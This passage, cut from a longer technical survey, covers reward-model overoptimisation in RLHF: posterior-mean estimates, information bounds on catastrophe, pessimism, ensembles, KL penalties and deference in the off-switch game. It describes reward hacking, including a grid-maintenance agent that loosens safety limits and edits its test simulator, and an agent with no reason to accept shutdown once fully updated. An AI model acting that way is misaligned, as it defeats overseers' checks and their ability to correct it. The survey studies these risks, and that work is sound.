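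They prove the same for Bradley–Terry judges by ranking each answer on its share of wins, but the policy surely loses far less through misranking than their bound allows. If the judges' noise is as large as the spread in utility, the bound drops below one standard deviation only when judges compare more than $10^{35}$ answers.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with $\log(pM)$. Under this rule, a hundred times as many comparisons justify adding 4.6 nats to the budget, which in best-of-$n$ means drawing a hundred times as many answers. The theory doesn't determine the budget exactly. With 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising at 9.9 nats, but the simple design gains nothing more after 5 nats.

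The logarithm comes from the assumption that utilities are independent, so that judging one answer reveals nothing about any other. If utility were a weighted sum of a few known features, enough comparisons would determine the weights, and only the KL budget would limit the gain. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of how well judgements carry over between prompts, but the model does not allow for generalisation from one answer to a similar one.

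### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to judge answers to 1,000 prompts, about a third of them on coding. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Then they applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 draws and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$. They also reweighted the same answers in proportion to $e^{\beta\hat u}$, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. In a noisy version, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6 per cent contradicted the gold model's preference.

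For each setting they fitted the curve $a+b\,f(M)$ to the peak gains of ten reward models. These are the shares of variation ($R^2$) that two choices of $f$ explain:

| Reward model | Labels | Optimisation | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Error-free | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B | Error-free | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 |
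| 0.6B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| 4B | Error-free | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

The experiment clearly rules out faster growth. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels and best-of-$n$, $\sqrt M$ explains 0.803 of the variation and $M$ only 0.571. But the experiment barely distinguishes $\log M$ from $\sqrt{\log M}$. The logarithm fits slightly better in both noisy runs of the smallest model, and the square root has a statistically significant advantage only for the larger models with error-free labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ is so nearly linear in $\log M$ that the two never differ by more than about 4 per cent of the total rise. Another hundredfold increase in comparisons would separate them further, adding 59 per cent of the rise seen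 so far under the square root and 74 per cent under the logarithm.

A good fit also isn't much evidence for the reasoning behind the formula. The constants $a$ and $b$ were free parameters, so the fit tests the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

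A more serious mismatch is that nobody had compared the test answers, so in the theoretical model their expected utility would be average and the gain would be zero. Even the training answers appeared in only one pair each. If utilities are independent, such data can raise a winner's expected utility by at most 0.56 standard deviations, however many pairs there are. The gains in the experiment must therefore come from the networks' ability to generalise, which is not part of the proof.

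Datasets with more comparisons also had more varied prompts and longer training. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each training step used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and allowed one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500. Finally, finding the best $n$ required the gold scores. A developer without a gold model would have to guess where the peak was, and would gain less.

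### Why true utility needn't fall

The formula describes a ceiling that flattens out, whereas the earlier curves rise and then fall. Aouad and colleagues' proof implies that the right kind of estimate would avoid the fall. It rates each answer at its *posterior mean*, the average true utility it could have given everything in the data:

$$\hat u(y)=E[\,u(y)\mid\text{data}\,]$$

A policy chooses using the comparisons and the list of admissible answers. The posterior mean already includes everything the comparisons reveal, and in this model the list reveals nothing about utility. So whichever answer the policy chooses, its true utility equals its estimate on average:

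$$E_\pi[u]=E_\pi[\hat u]$$

This holds for every policy. If more optimisation raises the average estimate by 0.5, it raises the average true utility by 0.5 too, so the estimate can't be overoptimised in expectation.

Answer D, whose true utility is −2, ranked first in the standard fit because of one lucky win over C. Suppose the developer knows that utilities are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among all answers that win a single comparison against C, the average utility is 1.2, so the posterior mean puts D at 1.2. That is far too high, but it is below A's 2, so the policy still chooses A. The policy would also choose A if there were 20 such answers, because each winner would get the same 1.2.

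The posterior mean also handles heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with t-distributed errors, an answer with an estimate of 40 has a posterior mean of only about 0.07, so a policy that maximised posterior means would choose an answer with a less extreme estimate instead.

Scarce data alone therefore can't explain a consistent fall in true utility. They limit how high true utility can rise, but optimising the posterior mean would lead to a plateau. If true utility consistently falls, the fitted estimate must differ from the posterior mean in a way that optimisation exploits. One likely reason is that standard training doesn't account for how uncertain each value is. Another is a wrong model of human error. For example, if judges overrate length, a posterior mean that assumes Bradley–Terry errors will overrate it too.

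The guarantee holds only on average over the possible true utilities and datasets, so true utility can still decline in a single training run through bad luck. The guarantee also requires the correct distribution of utilities, which nobody has for answers in general. Even with that distribution, nobody can calculate the posterior mean of a large neural network exactly.

### When the starting point is already good

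Aouad and colleagues' reference policy is no better than an arbitrary admissible answer, so optimising risks little utility. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that risks more. It knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy whose outcomes have the highest average estimated utility. The estimate scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment. True utilities lie between −1 and 1.

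Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by two reference values. The *contemporary value* is the best average true utility of a policy picked with no information about the environment or about utility. An untrained network controlling a humanoid robot is such a policy. The robot will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average true utility when an agent with full knowledge of its environment maximises a function unrelated to what people want. Such an agent may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the primordial value (plus half a standard deviation) and the contemporary value.

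One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An incompetent agent does little damage, because it can't write a change that the engineers accept. A highly capable agent that must minimise outages and pass periodic simulation tests could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count drops while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer could rule out this trick after noticing it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

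How much must the designer convey to prevent this? Marklund and colleagues measure it by the *mutual information* $I(u;\hat u)$, the number of bits that the estimate contains about the true utility. An estimate can't contain more bits than the data that produced it, and each comparison supplies at most one. Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits for performance to reach the threshold:

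$$I(u;\hat u)\ \geq\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. The *attainability* $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that an agent trying to bring about a particular outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. If some outcomes are easier to attain than others, the bound uses the attainability of the easiest one.

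The theorem's two main conditions are that the utilities of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the set of results the agent can achieve is independent of utility.

Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, with a utility of 1, and the rest have a utility of 0. Suppose also that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. We can picture the outcomes as sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the estimate needs a good top choice in every group. Making half of these top choices safe takes about 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits in total. That requires at least 2.3 million comparisons if comparisons are the only source of information.

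Marklund and colleagues think it would be impossible to supply the total feedback needed for real agents. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to give feedback on millions or billions of them.

Comparisons needn't supply all the bits, because the text a language model learns from also contains a great deal of information about what people want, as Wentworth assumes in arguing for alignment by default. The theorem applies to the total information from all sources, so a pretrained model may be much closer to meeting the requirement than its number of comparisons suggests.

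The bound also depends on how far the designer's information generalises. In a second version of the theorem, outcomes fall into known classes, and information about one outcome applies to its whole class but to no other. Attainability then means the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a class. Marklund and colleagues argue that this doesn't lower the bound much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they are wrong, the bound can fall sharply. In the example above, suppose each class contains a million outcomes and each is attainable independently of the rest. The agent could then reach a given class 63 per cent of the time, and the bound would drop from 2.3 million bits to 3.7. Whether specifying a safe objective is hopeless or easy therefore depends largely on how strongly attainability is correlated within classes, which the theorem doesn't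 settle.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) have since replaced their definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, calling the old one problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is far from obvious. The new scale runs from the *baseline value*, the value if nobody deploys the agent, down to the *orthogonal value*, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the baseline, and one that undoes centuries of human work ends up near the orthogonal value. Under the conditions of the original theorem, every outcome unrelated to utility has the same average, so the orthogonal value matches the primordial value and the change doesn't undermine the bound.

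### How limited capability can help

A designer who can't supply enough information can instead limit how strongly the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and maximises $\lambda$ times its estimated utility minus its KL divergence from that starting point. They prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a utility estimate containing no more than that amount, and a level of optimisation $\lambda$, with which the agent beats the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the starting policies may really be better than others.

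Their proof uses an estimate equal to $\eta$ times the true utility plus independent noise, where $\eta$ can be tiny. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent's average true utility $V$ starts to rise at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda}\Big|_{\lambda=0}=\eta\,E\big[\text{variance of true utility among the starting policies}\big]$$

This is positive, so the first small step helps on average even if the estimate is nearly all noise. More generally, the initial slope is the covariance between estimated and true utility under the starting policy. That is why best-of-six raised true utility in the example with D, even though best-of-1,000 was disastrous.

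Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' Law. It proves that a safe and useful level of optimisation exists for some estimate, but not for every estimate that training might produce. It also gives no way to find that level, and the gain may be very small.

### What separates the two models

Aouad and colleagues note that their set-up is close to that of Marklund and colleagues, yet optimisation brings at worst a plateau in one (given a posterior mean) and a catastrophe in the other. An obvious explanation is that Aouad and colleagues make the available options independent of utility, while Marklund and colleagues don't. But the theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes independence as well:

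| | Aouad and colleagues | Marklund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of different options | Independent, bell curve | Independent, same distribution, from −1 to 1 |
| Set of available options | Independent of utility | Independent of utility |
| Starting policy | As good as an arbitrary option | Much better than an arbitrary option |
| What the estimate leaves out | Nothing that bears on utility | Which outcome the starting policy leads to |

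The difference lies in the starting policy. Suppose again that one outcome in 100 is safe, but that doing nothing leads to a safe outcome 90 per cent of the time. The designer has conveyed a little information, so the posterior mean is 0.01 for most outcomes and 0.05 for a few. A fully capable agent chooses an outcome estimated at 0.05 over the outcome of doing nothing, estimated at 0.01. The estimate of 0.05 is accurate on average, but the agent has given up a 90 per cent chance of safety because the designer fixed the estimates without knowing which outcome doing nothing would lead to. An agent that revised the estimates with that knowledge would have done nothing.

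Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the present state of the world is evidence about utility. People have already shaped the world to suit themselves, they will keep improving it, and evolution has adapted their needs, such as oxygen, to their surroundings. In a small simulated grid where a person steadily moves towards a preferred square, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the difference comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from the person's further progress. These figures only illustrate the idea, because the example assumes the favourable start.

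The two bounds look much more alike once we allow for the starting point. Suppose that, in Aouad and colleagues' model, the present state is already $g$ standard deviations better than an arbitrary option. Rearranging their ceiling gives the minimum number of comparisons before an agent that considers every option can match what it already had:

$$M\ \geq\ \frac{e^{g^2/2}-1}{2p}$$

If every option is admissible, a head start of 3 requires at least 45 comparisons, and a head start of 6 requires about 33 million. If each option has only a one-in-a-million chance $p$ of being admissible, both numbers are a million times larger. This factor of $1/p$ plays the same role as $1/p_{\text{att}}$ in the information bound. In both cases, the designer needs judgements about many options that will turn out to be unavailable.

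Aouad and colleagues' assumption suits a system that picks among answers sampled from a language model. Every candidate comes from the reference policy, so at worst an uninformative estimate returns a typical answer. The assumption suits reinforcement learning less well as the policy moves further from the reference policy. Most possible strings of text are nonsense, and the reference policy learned to avoid them in pretraining. A policy that moves far from it loses that information, which the judges' comparisons don't contain.

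Marklund and colleagues' assumption suits an agent that can change things people already rely on, such as a power grid or a company's servers, and whose objective covers only a few of them. Their agent is far more capable than any real one, because it understands its environment completely and always finds the best policy according to its estimate. They also acknowledge that a system whose weights are fixed after training isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, and that researchers still need to work out when such systems are safe.

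## Guarding against errors in the estimate

Exact posterior means are impractical to compute for a large network, so developers use safeguards that need less computation. They lower the scores of answers that judges rarely compared, combine several estimates, keep the policy near its starting point, or continue collecting judgements while it trains. These safeguards work best against errors caused by scarce data and do little about mistakes that all the judges share.

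### Lower confidence bounds

*Pessimism* means optimising the lowest utility that is still plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues show why this can be necessary using an example with four options, W, X, Y and Z. Utility is a weighted sum of two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Judges compare W with X 10,000 times and X with Y once, and never see Z.

Y is better than X, but X wins their only comparison 27 per cent of the time. X and Y differ only in the first feature, so after such a win the fit raises that feature's weight as far as a preset limit on the weights allows:

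| Option | Features | True utility | Best-fitting estimate | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −2.5 |
| X | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −2.6 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A policy that trusts the best fit picks W, which is worse than Z by 1. Another million comparisons of W with X wouldn't help, because both have the same first feature. The average loss therefore never drops below about 0.27. (The 0.1 in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues is a cautious version of this figure.)

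The lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty for poor coverage:

$$\underline u(y)=\hat\theta\cdot x-f\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x},\qquad x=\phi(y)-\phi(Y)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the comparisons, where $z$ is the difference in features between the two options compared. The factor $f$ shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The bound applies to the difference from a fixed option, here Y, because comparisons reveal only differences. In the table, the penalty is about two standard errors. It is 4 for W and X, whose first feature depends on a single judgement, and 0.04 for Z. Z's penalty is small even though nobody compared Z, because Z differs from Y in the same way that W differs from X, and judges compared W with X thousands of times.

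Zhu and colleagues prove that if the data cover the best policy, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. The data cover a policy when the square root in the formula stays bounded for that policy. They needn't cover the bad options. If the data don't cover the best policy, the pessimistic policy still does nearly as well as any policy they do cover.

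But pessimism also rejects good options that judges rarely compared. Suppose the first weight were actually 1, so that W had a utility of 1.1. If X won its comparison, the data would be the same, and the pessimistic policy would still choose Z and lose 1 unit of utility.

The guarantee also requires a correct noise model and a utility that is linear in known features. For nonlinear utilities, Zhu and colleagues' error bound has a term that doesn't vanish with more data, and they say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. The penalty also doesn't correct a bias that judges share, such as overrating length.

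### Several estimates instead of one

Developers usually measure uncertainty in neural reward models by training several and checking where their scores differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such *ensembles* as still the predominant approach. Suppose five models all score A at 2, but score the bad answer D at 6, −2, −1, −2 and −1. The average for D is 0, so a policy that maximises the average chooses A. If the first model scored D above 16, that policy would choose D, but a policy that maximises the minimum score would still choose A.

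Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested optimising the average of several reward models' scores, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They used a gold model of 7 billion parameters as the true utility function and ensembles of five much smaller models, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles raised the final gold score over optimising a single member by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the average still led to overoptimisation, while the other two methods didn't.

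Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced it, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

The five models learned from the same data and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. If D wins its only comparison by luck, all five learn from that result and may all rate D above A. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. Even with separate pretraining, policies exploited errors that every member shared.

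Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how shared errors limit an ensemble. If $J$ judges each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, their average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the first term but not the shared part. In one of their tests with small models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If the judges were equally noisy, that implies a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. For light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab's limit on how far best-of-n can overstate utility is proportional to the standard deviation of the judges' average error. Compared with a single judge, four such judges lower that limit by 18 per cent, whereas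 four independent judges would halve it.

The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because the test measured errors against another learned model. That model's random errors look like errors shared by all the judges, which makes the ensemble seem less diverse than it is. If the model makes the same mistakes as the judges, the ensemble seems more diverse than it is.

Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. Adding some amount to an answer's true utility and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Five judges who agree may therefore all be right or all be wrong in the same way, and only outside evidence can show which.

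Afrin and Shihab had such evidence for school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Choosing answers by the average of five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other way of combining the judges was clearly better than the plain average. With 32 sampled answers per problem, choosing by the average gave a correct answer for 10 per cent of problems, though 37 per cent had a correct answer among the samples.

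Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training and scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by putting three scoring layers on one shared network. It reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models, with one pass through the data instead of three. But the shared network is another source of errors common to all the members.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

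Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, work out exactly how far a KL penalty lets the policy move when utilities lie between 0 and 1. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for any such utility function satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta}\ \leq\ \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\ \leq\ e^{1/\beta}$$

An overrated answer can therefore become at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as common. The assumed range rules out the heavy-tailed errors that make a KL penalty ineffective.

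The penalty also makes learning faster in theory. Without it, an estimation error of size $e$ can make the policy switch to an answer that is worse by about $e$. The penalty keeps the policy's shift small, and near the maximum of a smooth objective, a small shift lowers the objective by an amount proportional to $e^2$. The squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so getting within $\varepsilon$ of the target takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. When the policy collects new comparisons as it learns, its *regret*, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, grows only as $\log T$.

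Zhao and colleagues had reached these rates earlier in 2025 by using deliberately pessimistic or optimistic estimates. Wu and colleagues prove that the ordinary best fit reaches the same rates if the candidate functions include the true one and, for a fixed dataset, the data cover the target policy.

However, the target is the policy with the highest true utility *minus the KL penalty*. Suppose the reference policy gives the best answer, with a utility of 1, only 1 per cent of the time, and all its other answers have a utility of 0:

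| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | How often the target policy gives the best answer | Largest possible increase in any answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 per cent | 2.7 times |
| 0.2 | 60 per cent | 148 times |
| 0.1 | 99.6 per cent | 22,026 times |

With $\beta$ at 1, a policy could have zero regret and still give a worthless answer 97 per cent of the time. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty, which moves the target closer to the best policy but gives less protection against errors in the estimate. It also weakens the guarantee, since one of Wu and colleagues' regret bounds contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which grows as $\beta$ falls.

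*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) measures regret against the policy with the highest true utility. For utilities linear in known features, regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, and Jia proves that no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. The logarithmic rate is therefore partly due to an easier target.

### Asking again as the policy changes

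A policy trained on a fixed dataset can exploit an overrated answer indefinitely. If judges also compare the policy's latest answers, they see the overrated ones as soon as the policy starts producing them. These comparisons don't correct underrated answers, because the policy stops producing them.

Jia's algorithm therefore draws one answer from the current policy and another from an exploring policy, chosen for features that earlier comparisons cover poorly. After each judgement, it considers every reward function that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the previous policy across these functions.

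Another option is to start from a reward function that a person has written and use comparisons only to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a policy on the written reward, compares its behaviour with a reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the reward, then repeats the process with the corrected reward. In one of its tests, the written reward is the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and the policy learns to block the slip road with self-driving cars so that nobody else can join.

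When the written reward ranks two stretches of behaviour wrongly, the method can correct it by raising the reward of the better stretch or lowering that of the worse. It favours lowering, since written rewards usually fail by being too high for some unforeseen behaviour. It also discourages corrections where the written reward already agrees with the judge. Both preferences fade over time, so enough data can override them.

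The researchers tested the method on simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes, with three training runs each. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four, including learning a reward from scratch. In traffic, its advantage over at least one alternative was never statistically significant. The repaired rewards for traffic and lockdowns also withstood longer optimisation, but in the insulin simulation the policy eventually got worse.

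The researchers prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that judges make no errors and go by regret in the earlier sense, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. In the experiments, a program made noisy judgements based on total reward. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover judges who share a bias.

### Losing the best answer when the utility is known

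Optimisation can go wrong even with a perfect estimate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study *policy gradient*, which repeatedly changes the policy in the direction that raises its average utility fastest. In the simplest case, each answer has its own score $\theta_y$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. A step of size $\alpha$ then changes the score by

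$$\alpha\,\pi(y)\,\big(u(y)-\text{average utility}\big)$$

The factor $\pi(y)$ means that common answers gain more than rare ones. Suppose the policy gives answer A (utility 2) 2 per cent of the time, B (utility 1) 78 per cent and C (utility 0) 20 per cent. A step of size 1 raises A's score by 0.02 and B's by 0.14. The average utility rises from 0.82 to 0.86, but A's probability falls to 1.9 per cent.

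Huang and colleagues prove that this *coverage collapse* can be severe. In their worst case, the original policy gives the best answer at least one time in six, so 25 draws would include it about 99 per cent of the time. But policy gradient drives the probability of that answer almost to zero while average utility keeps rising. The number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible utility then grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The gradients in this example are exact, so neither noise nor a wrong estimate causes the collapse.

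A KL penalty towards the original policy doesn't prevent the collapse. It has to be weak enough to let the policy approach the best answer, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the best answer has nearly disappeared.

The remedy is to use a strong penalty but reset its reference to the latest policy after each round. If every round finds its exact optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is

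$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,u(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is still the original policy. With $\beta$ at 1, A's probability in the example rises from 2 per cent to 6 after one round, 79 after five and 99.8 after ten. A single round with $\beta$ at 0.1 has the same optimum as those ten rounds, but policy gradient may get stuck on the way there. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate rounds also work if their errors are small enough. They show this for simplified versions of two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, assuming that the reward is linear in fixed features.

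With a learned utility, though, resets remove the protection that a fixed reference provides. In the earlier example, the original policy gives D in 1 per cent of cases, and the estimate rates D at 3 instead of −2. With resets, average true utility rises from 0.97 to 1.39 after one round, then falls to −1.27 after five and −1.99 after ten. Resets are therefore safer when a program can check the answers than when the utility comes from sparse comparisons, unless judges also compare new answers between rounds.

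### Deferring to people

An agent could also treat its own uncertainty as a reason to let people overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). An agent can take an action of unknown utility $U$, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let a person decide. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is worth

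$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \geq\ \max(E[U],0)$$

so the agent never does better by acting alone. For example, if the action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 2 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −2, acting is worth 0.8 on average and proposing is worth 1.4.

People make mistakes, which weakens the case for deferring. In this example, if the person decides wrongly with probability $q$, proposing is worth $1.4-2q$, so the agent should defer only if $q$ is below 30 per cent. More generally, when a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, an agent that leans towards acting should defer only while it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. A person whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model misjudges an action worth 2 or −2 about 12 per cent of the time, so the agent stops deferring once it is more than 88 per cent sure that the action is good.

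Yudkowsky calls the resulting objection the problem of *fully updated deference*. The agent defers to people because it expects to learn from their decisions, so once it has learned all it expects to, it has no reason to obey them. It might even prefer to learn what it needs by watching people rather than letting them switch it off.

Obedience is unnecessary by then only if the agent knows what people want, which depends on its assumptions about people being right. If judges overrate B for its length and the agent assumes Bradley–Terry errors, it will become almost certain that B is better than A by 0.5. When a more careful person objects to B, the agent will treat the objection as noise. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar point with examples in which programming errors remove an agent's incentive to shut down on command.

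Defenders can also reply that a well-designed agent would never become so certain, because it would allow for many kinds of human error, for changes in what people want, and for new questions in new situations. This uncertainty could prolong deference considerably, but only if the agent also expects to learn from the person's decision about what it doesn't know. If it is unsure whether people like length or merely overrate it, and it expects the same decision either way, asking them won't help it find out.

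Carey suggests making shutdown depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small component that people can verify. An agent built this way would shut down on command even if its estimate of the person's utility were wrong. But the designer would have to ensure that the agent had no incentive to disable that component.

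## Testing whether the estimate is good enough

The estimate can still be wrong with any of these safeguards, and a developer can't check it directly because nobody knows the true utilities. Developers usually measure *held-out accuracy* instead. They set aside some comparisons, fit the estimate to the rest, and count how often it gives the winner of a held-out comparison a higher utility than the loser.

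### Accuracy and its ceiling

Even the true utility function doesn't score 100 per cent on this test. In the running example, judges prefer A to B 73.1 per cent of the time, so the best prediction for that pair, always A, is right 73.1 per cent of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the best possible accuracy overall is 78.1 per cent. An accuracy of 73 per cent could therefore come from a perfect estimate tested on hard pairs or a poor one tested on easy pairs.

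To find out how hard the pairs are, a developer can have several people judge each one. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first answer, which is how *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the target for an automatic judge. Then

$$P(\text{two annotators agree})=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad \text{best possible accuracy}=\max(p,\,1-p)$$

Two annotators agree about A and B 60.7 per cent of the time, but a perfect estimate predicts one annotator's choice 73.1 per cent of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is usually above the agreement rate and never below it.

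In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound on accuracy, and concludes that most of the remaining error in its model, which is 65.7 per cent accurate, comes from ambiguous pairs. But that rate of agreement is consistent with a ceiling of anywhere from 71.4 to 82.7 per cent for predicting one expert's choice. The ceiling is 71.4 per cent if every pair is either obvious or a coin toss, and 82.7 per cent if all pairs are equally hard. For predicting the majority of three experts, it could be as high as 92 per cent. The model may therefore have much more room to improve than the paper suggests.

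The ceiling also depends on the question voters are asked. *UrbanAlign* (2026) randomly splits the people who voted on each pair of street images into two groups and compares the groups' majorities. The majorities agreed on 78.4 per cent of pairs when voters were asked which place looked livelier, and on 86.7 per cent when they were asked which looked more depressing.

An automatic judge can agree with the majority score more often than people agree with one another, even if it is no better at scoring than they are, because a majority is less noisy than one person's rating. For *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images against a rubric. Pairs of people gave the same score 57.6 per cent of the time, whereas the automatic judge matched the majority score 67.9 per cent of the time.

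Two estimates tested on the same pairs can be compared without knowing the ceiling, because it is the same for both. *DualEval* (2026) compares a proprietary and a public reward model this way, excluding ties. The proprietary model predicted the winner chosen by humans more often in both mathematics (87.5 against 70.8 per cent of 120 pairs) and coding (73.9 against 57.3 per cent of 195 pairs).

However, the worse estimate can have higher held-out accuracy if judges share a bias. If they overrate B by 1.5 because of its length, an estimate that includes the bias correctly predicts 62.2 per cent of the comparisons between A and B, while the true utility predicts 37.8 per cent. Held-out comparisons also come from the same source as the training data, so they seldom include the unusual answers that a policy finds when it optimises hard.

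### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on the order of the estimates. *Calibration* also tests the size of the margins. As *RewardUQ* defines it, an estimate is calibrated if, among all the comparisons where it gives the first answer a 70 per cent chance of winning, the first answer does win 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. To measure this, one groups comparisons with similar predictions and averages the gaps between prediction and result:

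$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{average prediction}_m-\text{share of wins}_m\big|$$

where group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ comparisons. Suppose the estimate is (4, 2, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0):

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first answer wins | Actual share of wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| B against C | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
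| A against C | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.101 |

When the pairs are equally common, the calibration error is 0.13, even though the accuracy is the best possible. Halving the estimates would remove the error. Without this correction, a KL penalty will be half as strong relative to utility as the developer intended.

A calibrated estimate can also be useless. If it rates every answer the same, it predicts 50 per cent for every pair, which is right on average when the answers appear in random order. Calibration on one set of comparisons doesn't guarantee calibration on another, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out for pairs that an active method selects. For example, the earlier estimate that rates D at 3 instead of −2 can be perfectly calibrated on A, B and C, but it gives D a 73 per cent chance of beating A when the real chance is under 2 per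 cent.

### Accurate estimates that barely change the policy

An estimate can put every pair in the right order and still be poor for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to the variance of the estimated utility across the policy's own answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}[\hat u]=\tfrac12\,E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(\hat u(y)-\hat u(y'))^2\big]$$

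Policy gradient depends on how far each estimate is from the average, so it hardly changes a policy whose usual answers all have nearly the same estimate. For example, suppose the policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and almost never gives D:

| | True utility | Accurate but nearly flat estimate | Estimate with B and C in the wrong order |
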